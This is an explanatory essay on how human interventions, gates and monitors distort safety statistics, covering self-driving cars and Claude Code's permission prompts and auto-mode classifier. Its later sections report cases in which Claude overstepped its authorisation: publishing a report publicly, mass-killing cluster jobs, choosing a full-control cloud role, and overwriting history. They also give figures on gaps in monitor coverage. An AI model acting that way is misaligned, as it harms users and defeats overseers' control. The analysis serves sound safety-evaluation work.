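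Bayesian statistics can use such knowledge. An analyst first assigns a probability to each possible death rate (the *prior*), then updates these probabilities with the test results. When the data contain few or no deaths, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can make the car look safer than anyone has reason to believe.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. The analyst states only what they can defend, such as being 90% confident that the car has met its design target. The method then searches through every prior that fits this statement and reports the least favourable result. Let ε be the target rate, θ the confidence that the car has met it, and p the rate that the analyst wants to rule out exceeding. For n miles without a death, Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior puts all its weight on two cars, a good one that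 only just meets the target and a bad one that is only just worse than p. The confidence that the true rate is at most p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the target death rate is 100 times lower than the human rate. An analyst who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the target needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. An analyst who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, which is more than an analyst using no prior would need. After one death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 243 million for the standard method.

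It can also carry evidence over from one software version to the next. If the old version has driven its 69 million miles and the analyst is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version must drive another 19 million miles without a death. If the analyst is 80% confident, it must drive 170 million. That is more than the 69 million the old version needed, because the analyst's 90% confidence that the car meets the target applied only to the old version.

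The method protects against an overconfident prior but doesn't account for a safety driver's help. If drivers prevent 99 of every 100 otherwise fatal errors, 69 million supervised miles support a claim only about the death rate of the car and driver together, and the rate for the car alone could be 100 times higher.

A prior that is cautious for one question can be optimistic for another. The prior that gives the highest expected death rate is usually different from the one that gives the lowest confidence in p. Zhao and colleagues show that using either prior to answer the other question gives a result that is too favourable.

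### Fifty thousand decisions by a safety monitor

Salako and Muhammad find a similar problem in the records themselves. The automatic monitor described in the first section fails when it intervenes although the car's plan was safe (a *false alarm*) or allows a dangerous plan (a *miss*).

To count these failures, someone has to label each decision as right or wrong. They can base the label on what happens next if the monitor allows the plan and nobody intervenes later, but if the monitor intervenes, they need a counterfactual reconstruction like Waymo's. In one line of the invented log, the car is 22.4 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 metres per second, about three seconds from contact. The monitor intervenes, and the reconstruction shows that it didn't need to. Two decisions later, at 20.9 metres, the monitor allows a plan, and the recorded events show that the plan was dangerous.

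Salako and Muhammad's full example has 50,000 decisions, of which two are false alarms, two are misses and 49,996 are correct. This gives a failure rate of one in 12,500. Actual events confirmed the misses, but the false alarms were identified using a simulator. If the monitor had intervened 200 times and the simulator got 1% of those cases wrong, two labels would be wrong, enough to account for both false alarms. Salako and Muhammad assume that all the labels are correct, so their calculations leave out this uncertainty.

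They ask what happens if a record gives the number of failures but not their type. Suppose a monitor is one of two kinds, and an analyst gives the good kind a probability of 90%:

| | Good monitor | Bad monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Misses | about 1 in 10,000 | never |

The monitor then fails once. If the record shows only "one failure", the good monitor was a tenth as likely as the bad one to produce it, and the analyst's confidence that the monitor is good drops from 90% to 47%. If the record shows "one false alarm", the good monitor was 10,000 times less likely to produce it, and confidence drops to 0.09%, so the less detailed record leaves the analyst much too confident.

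Conservative inference doesn't prevent this, because it uses the worst prior for whichever record the analyst has. Salako and Muhammad prove that if the analyst can set a minimum only for the total failure rate, one failure of a known type reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. This is because a sceptic can always argue that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way. If the record omits the failure's type, the same analyst regains 95% confidence after a finite number of successes. An analyst who can set a minimum for each type of failure can also regain confidence when the record includes the type, but in one case this takes about 1,000 times as many successes as when the record omits it. When there are no failures, both records give the same result.

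When a record doesn't give the type of each failure, they repeat the calculation for every possible combination of types and keep the lowest confidence. For two failures, they try two false alarms, two misses, and one of each. California's old takeover totals were even less detailed, since they didn't separate necessary takeovers from needless ones.

The calculations also assume that successive decisions are independent, which is rarely true on a real road. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about this assumption, confidence first rose as successes accumulated and then fell towards zero, because a very long run without failures can also mean that the roads were easy.

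## Coding agents behind permission prompts

A coding agent can stop and wait, so the person overseeing it can see a risky step before it happens, whereas a safety driver has to spot danger while the car is moving. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long worked this way by default, asking the user to approve or refuse before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these permission prompts.

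In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in which a language-model classifier makes these decisions. Since August 14, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, but most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check decides whether to block it. If an action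 is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if no user is present. One log can therefore contain actions blocked by the classifier, actions refused by the user and runs that were stopped.

### One dangerous command per tester

To compare the two gates, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

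They stopped the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

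The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The programmer Simon Willison finds the main result believable. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he agrees that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic also says in its earlier article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, but the study compares the classifier with people who mostly don't check that carefully.

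### Fewer refusals from the same agent

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose an agent proposes 200 dangerous commands to fresh users and another 200 to tired ones. At these rates, the fresh users stop 34 and the tired ones stop 10. Someone who counts refusals would see a 70% drop and might conclude that the agent had become safer, although it proposed the same number of dangerous commands to both groups.

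As with safety drivers, a better system can make this worse. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people grow complacent when an agent rarely fails, so they find its remaining mistakes harder to notice. Users also start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks bypassed, so those sessions may contain no refusals, whatever the agent does.

Refusal rates also depend on what users are asked to approve. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives people one decision to think about instead of dozens, although many rejected plans were probably just not what the user wanted.

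Experienced users intervene differently from new ones. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. An analyst who counted only refused prompts would think oversight had declined with experience, while counting only interruptions would make it look as if the agent had got worse.

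Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which is some evidence that it really improved. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so a second check on those judgements would be useful.

Switching gates also changes the record. If 1,000 dangerous commands reach the gate, people with the testers' catch rate would let 864 run, while the classifier would let 110 run. The logged harm would fall by 87% even though the agent is the same, and the number of dangerous commands that are blocked, and so have no recorded outcome, would rise from 136 to 890. Comparing Claude Code's harm record from before and after August 2026 would therefore attribute the new gate's effect to the agent.

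### Dividing by the catch rate

Planted commands make it possible to correct for a tired overseer. If users stopped k real dangerous commands, and c is the share of planted ones that they stop, the estimated number of dangerous commands is

N = k / c.

In the example above, this gives 34 / 0.17 = 200 for the fresh users and 10 / 0.05 = 200 for the tired ones. The estimates are equal, even though refusals dropped, because each count is divided by that group's catch rate. Dividing both counts by the overall rate of 13.6% would give 250 and 74, so the planted commands have to appear at the same points in a session as the real ones.

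Before using refusals to estimate the number of dangerous commands, someone must separate the refusals that stopped a danger from the rest. Out of 10,000 prompts, users refuse about 300. If all 300 were dangerous, and users refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, there would be about 2,200 dangerous commands, or more than one prompt in five. That is hard to believe. It is more likely that people usually refuse a command because they want something done differently.

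The planted commands must also be about as easy to spot as the real ones. Suppose an agent proposes 100 blatantly dangerous commands, of which users stop 30%, and 100 disguised ones, of which they stop 2%. If the planted commands are all blatant, the 32 stopped commands give an estimate of 32 / 0.3, or about 107, instead of 200, which leaves out nearly all the disguised ones. Willison describes a disguised command in which a package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running its tests, but the program that fetches them steals the user's data. Planting more blatant commands would not show how often users miss one like this.

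The classifier's miss rate varies between tests for the same reason:

| Test of the classifier | Missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions by Claude that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 commands from the tester study | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

The first two results are from an earlier version. If the classifier blocks 890 dangerous commands, about 67 others get through at a miss rate of 7%, and about 182 at 17%. The test on 52 real actions looks like the best guide to ordinary use, and Anthropic calls its result "the honest number", but it included only actions that an employee had refused or a later check had flagged. The classifier may miss a larger share of the dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

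Small tests add random error. If a team plants 100 commands and its users stop five, the catch rate is probably between 1.6% and 11%. If the same users stopped ten real dangerous commands, the total number of real dangerous commands could be from about 90 to 600. Planting more commands narrows the range, but users who find out about the tests may start to read every prompt. That is good for safety, but the measured rate then applies only while the tests continue.

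### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

A company might be able to estimate the number of dangerous commands without planting any, by having two reviewers judge the same actions. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The tester study can be used to check this method because the true number of dangerous commands is known. The calculation is an illustration based on the published counts, not one of Anthropic's results.

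The classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers stopped, or 95.8%. If those 143 were a fair sample of all the dangerous commands, the 937 commands that the classifier blocked would also be 95.8% of the total:

N = 937 × 143 / 137 ≈ 978.

The true number is 1,053, so the estimate is 7% too low. The two reviewers together caught 943 of these commands, so the method only had to estimate how many they both missed. It predicted 35, but the actual number was 110, about three times as many.

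The method fails because the testers and the classifier tend to catch the same commands, which makes the estimate too low. The classifier blocked 96% of the commands that testers stopped, but only 88% of those they approved. This difference is too large to be chance, and presumably arose because some commands looked more alarming than others. A larger study would have the same bias. If two reviewers tended to miss very different commands, their catches would overlap less and the estimate would be too high.

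Ordinary logs don't show which commands both the classifier and the user would stop. In auto mode, a command that the classifier blocks never reaches the user, so nobody learns whether the user would have stopped it. To find out, a company would have to run the classifier without showing or acting on its verdicts while users make the decisions. This method needs both verdicts on every command, whereas a comparison of stricter and more lenient reviewers, as in the bail cases, works even if each reviewer has separate tasks.

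### What flagged sessions can show

Anthropic also compared the two gates in real use. From May to June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, on a scale from 0 to 10. A grade of 7 means damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, which holds the live data that a company's customers depend on. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

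Both figures describe the agent and its gate together, so they compare gates rather than agents. They have the advantage of covering real work, but they are shares of flagged sessions, and the two modes may not have been flagged equally often. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1% of the manual ones and 3% of the auto-mode ones, there would be 63 harmful sessions among the flagged manual ones and 72 among the flagged auto-mode ones. Auto mode would then have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage.

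Users also chose their mode, and some based the choice on how risky the work was. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each step by hand when his work touches production infrastructure. Sessions like his raise the rate of harm for manual approval, even if he is an excellent reviewer, because the work is riskier to begin with. Similarly, blood-pressure drugs can look harmful in hospital records because the patients who take them are already at higher risk.

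The data came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. Other customers, such as companies with valuable code, may work differently.

The change of default in August offers a better comparison. Users who had never picked a mode moved to auto mode because the default changed, not because of their task. An analyst could take all their sessions from shortly before and after the switch, flagged or not, and compare the rates of serious harm. Users who then went back to manual approval would have to stay in the "after" group, or the choice of mode would bias the result again. A new model released in the same weeks would also confound the comparison.

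### How long an agent runs before something ends it

Anthropic's autonomy study measured how long Claude Code works on its own. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

A turn ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user interrupts. These are competing events, as in the hospital section, and the length of a turn depends on all of them. Turn lengths are therefore not times to failure, and a dangerous mistake may not end the turn.

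Removing one reason for stopping makes runs longer even if the agent stays the same. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default. Suppose permission prompts interrupt an agent 0.8 times per minute and everything else interrupts it 0.1 times per minute. The average time between interruptions is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1 minutes. Without the prompts it is 1 / 0.1 = 10 minutes, which is nine times as long. If the agent makes a serious mistake once every 100 minutes, removing the prompts doesn't change that rate.

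Interruptions aren't a good measure of failures either because, as with takeovers in self-driving cars, only some of them point to a mistake by the agent. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

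A coding agent censors its own run when it stops to ask a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, so its questions cut short the runs in which it was probably most likely to fail. Asking is often right, but a question can also replace a likely failure, as Cursor found when Composer learned to avoid risky edits. To estimate time to failure from such logs, an analyst would need to know why each run ended, whether anything had already gone wrong, and what made the agent ask.

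### Half-lives measured in tests

Tests avoid most of these problems because nobody steps in. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task takes a skilled person and how often an agent completes it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model fits METR's early results. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, its probability of completing a task of length t is

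S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks completes 25% of two-hour tasks. The minutes are those that a person would need, not the time for which the agent runs.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in those results, had a half-life of 59 minutes. The formula predicts that it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Ord considers this close enough given the noise in the data. He suggests that long tasks consist of many steps and that failing any one of them ruins the task, but he didn't formally test whether another curve fits better. The 59-minute figure is long out of date. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities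 are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, while the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's turns in Anthropic's study was about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two numbers measure different things, but still takes them as a sign that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. However, a 50% success rate is too low for most work. With a half-life of five hours, Ord's formula gives a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a person about four minutes, so users who stay close by may be acting sensibly.

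A constant failure rate would also make gated logs easy to analyse if interruptions were unrelated to danger. The analyst would divide the number of failures by the total hours observed. With 20 failures in 1,000 hours, the rate is 2% per hour and the half-life is about 35 hours. But if users also stopped 60 runs that were just about to fail, the agent alone would have had 80 failures in about the same time, and its half-life would be less than nine hours.

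Selective interruptions can make a constant failure rate appear to fall during a run. Suppose 500 shaky runs fail at a rate of 10% per step and 500 solid ones fail at 1%. In the first step, 5.5% of all runs fail. If an overseer then stops four in five of the remaining shaky runs, only about 2.4% of the others fail in the second step. The agent appears to have become more reliable because the overseer has removed most of the shaky runs. Ord notes that mixing easy and hard tasks produces a similar decline without any overseer.

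In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) applied survival analysis to a test in which they could see the whole run. They based it on the marshmallow experiment, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a language model chose between taking a reward of 1, which ended the run and counted as failure, and waiting for a reward of 2 at the end. Runs were censored only because the test stopped at step 20, regardless of how they were going, so the Kaplan-Meier estimator from the hospital section was appropriate.

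The models failed in 14,025 of 84,540 runs. A constant failure rate would have to be about 1% per step to produce that total, but 6.2% of runs failed at the first step. Some models failed at a nearly constant rate, some failed mostly at the start, and others had a second peak late in the run. A model told to act as a child had almost nine times the odds of giving in at any given step as one acting as an adult.

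The researchers say their test doesn't represent real deployment, and waiting for a marshmallow has little in common with repairing software. Most of the models were also small or old. Still, the results are a reason not to assume a constant rate for a new kind of task, especially where permission prompts prevent us from observing the runs that could disprove it.

### When the monitor stays silent

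Developers also monitor agents without blocking them, by having a model read the records afterwards. The log then includes the outcomes of the agents' actions, but somebody has to notice the bad ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses both monitoring and blocking to argue that misaligned models, meaning models with harmful aims or tendencies their developers didn't intend, are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

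Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to alignment training, which is meant to give models the intended aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

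The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but METR says that no redactions were made and that its conclusions didn't change.

The strength of the monitor matters most when it finds nothing. If a monitor catches a share c of serious incidents and raises no alarm in n runs, the upper limit on the incident rate at 95% confidence is about

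3 / (n × c).

If a million runs raise no alarm, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is 3.3 per million if the monitor catches 90% of incidents, but 30 per million if it catches 10%. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), only about half of the text that agents process reaches the monitor, and people read about 50 runs a week. Even a perfect monitor would miss about half of the incidents if they were spread evenly across that text. If people picked their 50 runs at random and one run in 10,000 contained an incident, their chance of reading one in a year would be only 23%.

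Anthropic can measure c by planting incidents but, as before, a monitor that catches artificial misbehaviour may miss the real kind. The reassurance from limited capabilities may also be temporary. Kinniment and colleagues published their finding of rapid improvement only a month after the review.

### Running the refused command in a copy

When a gate blocks a command, the log doesn't record whether the block was necessary. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But the earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one needless block, so Gusto's figure could reflect real dangers or false alarms.

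A company can find out what a blocked command would have done by running it in an isolated copy of the project. The company saves the files, the settings and the agent's conversation, then runs the command in the copy and compares the result with the original. If the command deletes a week of unsaved work, the files are missing from the copy but the user still has them. To see later consequences, the company can let the agent continue in the copy, several times if its behaviour varies. Zhao and colleagues used restored sandboxes in this way to estimate an agent's harm rate under a new gate.

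This works best for damage inside the project. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks a sandbox's isolation, and many of the worst commands need one or the other. Anthropic gives three examples of actions that auto mode blocked inside the company:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Without a network connection, the copy would show a failed upload and no harm. With one, the report would really become public. A fake website could record the attempt, and in this case that is enough, because publishing the report is itself the harm.
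- Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Copying such a cluster would be very expensive. A harmless trial run could list what the command would have hit, but not how much work each job would have lost.
- Asked to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. In a copy, nothing bad would happen right away. The danger depends on who uses the role later, and no short replay can show that.

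The copies also need the original's passwords and data for the command to behave the same way, and these could then leak from the copies too. Customers may not allow this. If only some of them agree, or if the company replays only commands that are easy to isolate, the results will be weak evidence about the other customers or commands.

Whether a block was right sometimes depends on whether the user had agreed to the action, which a replay can't show. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and Claude tried to overwrite the history stored on the server. A replay can show exactly which history would be lost, but someone would have to ask the user whether they wanted that.
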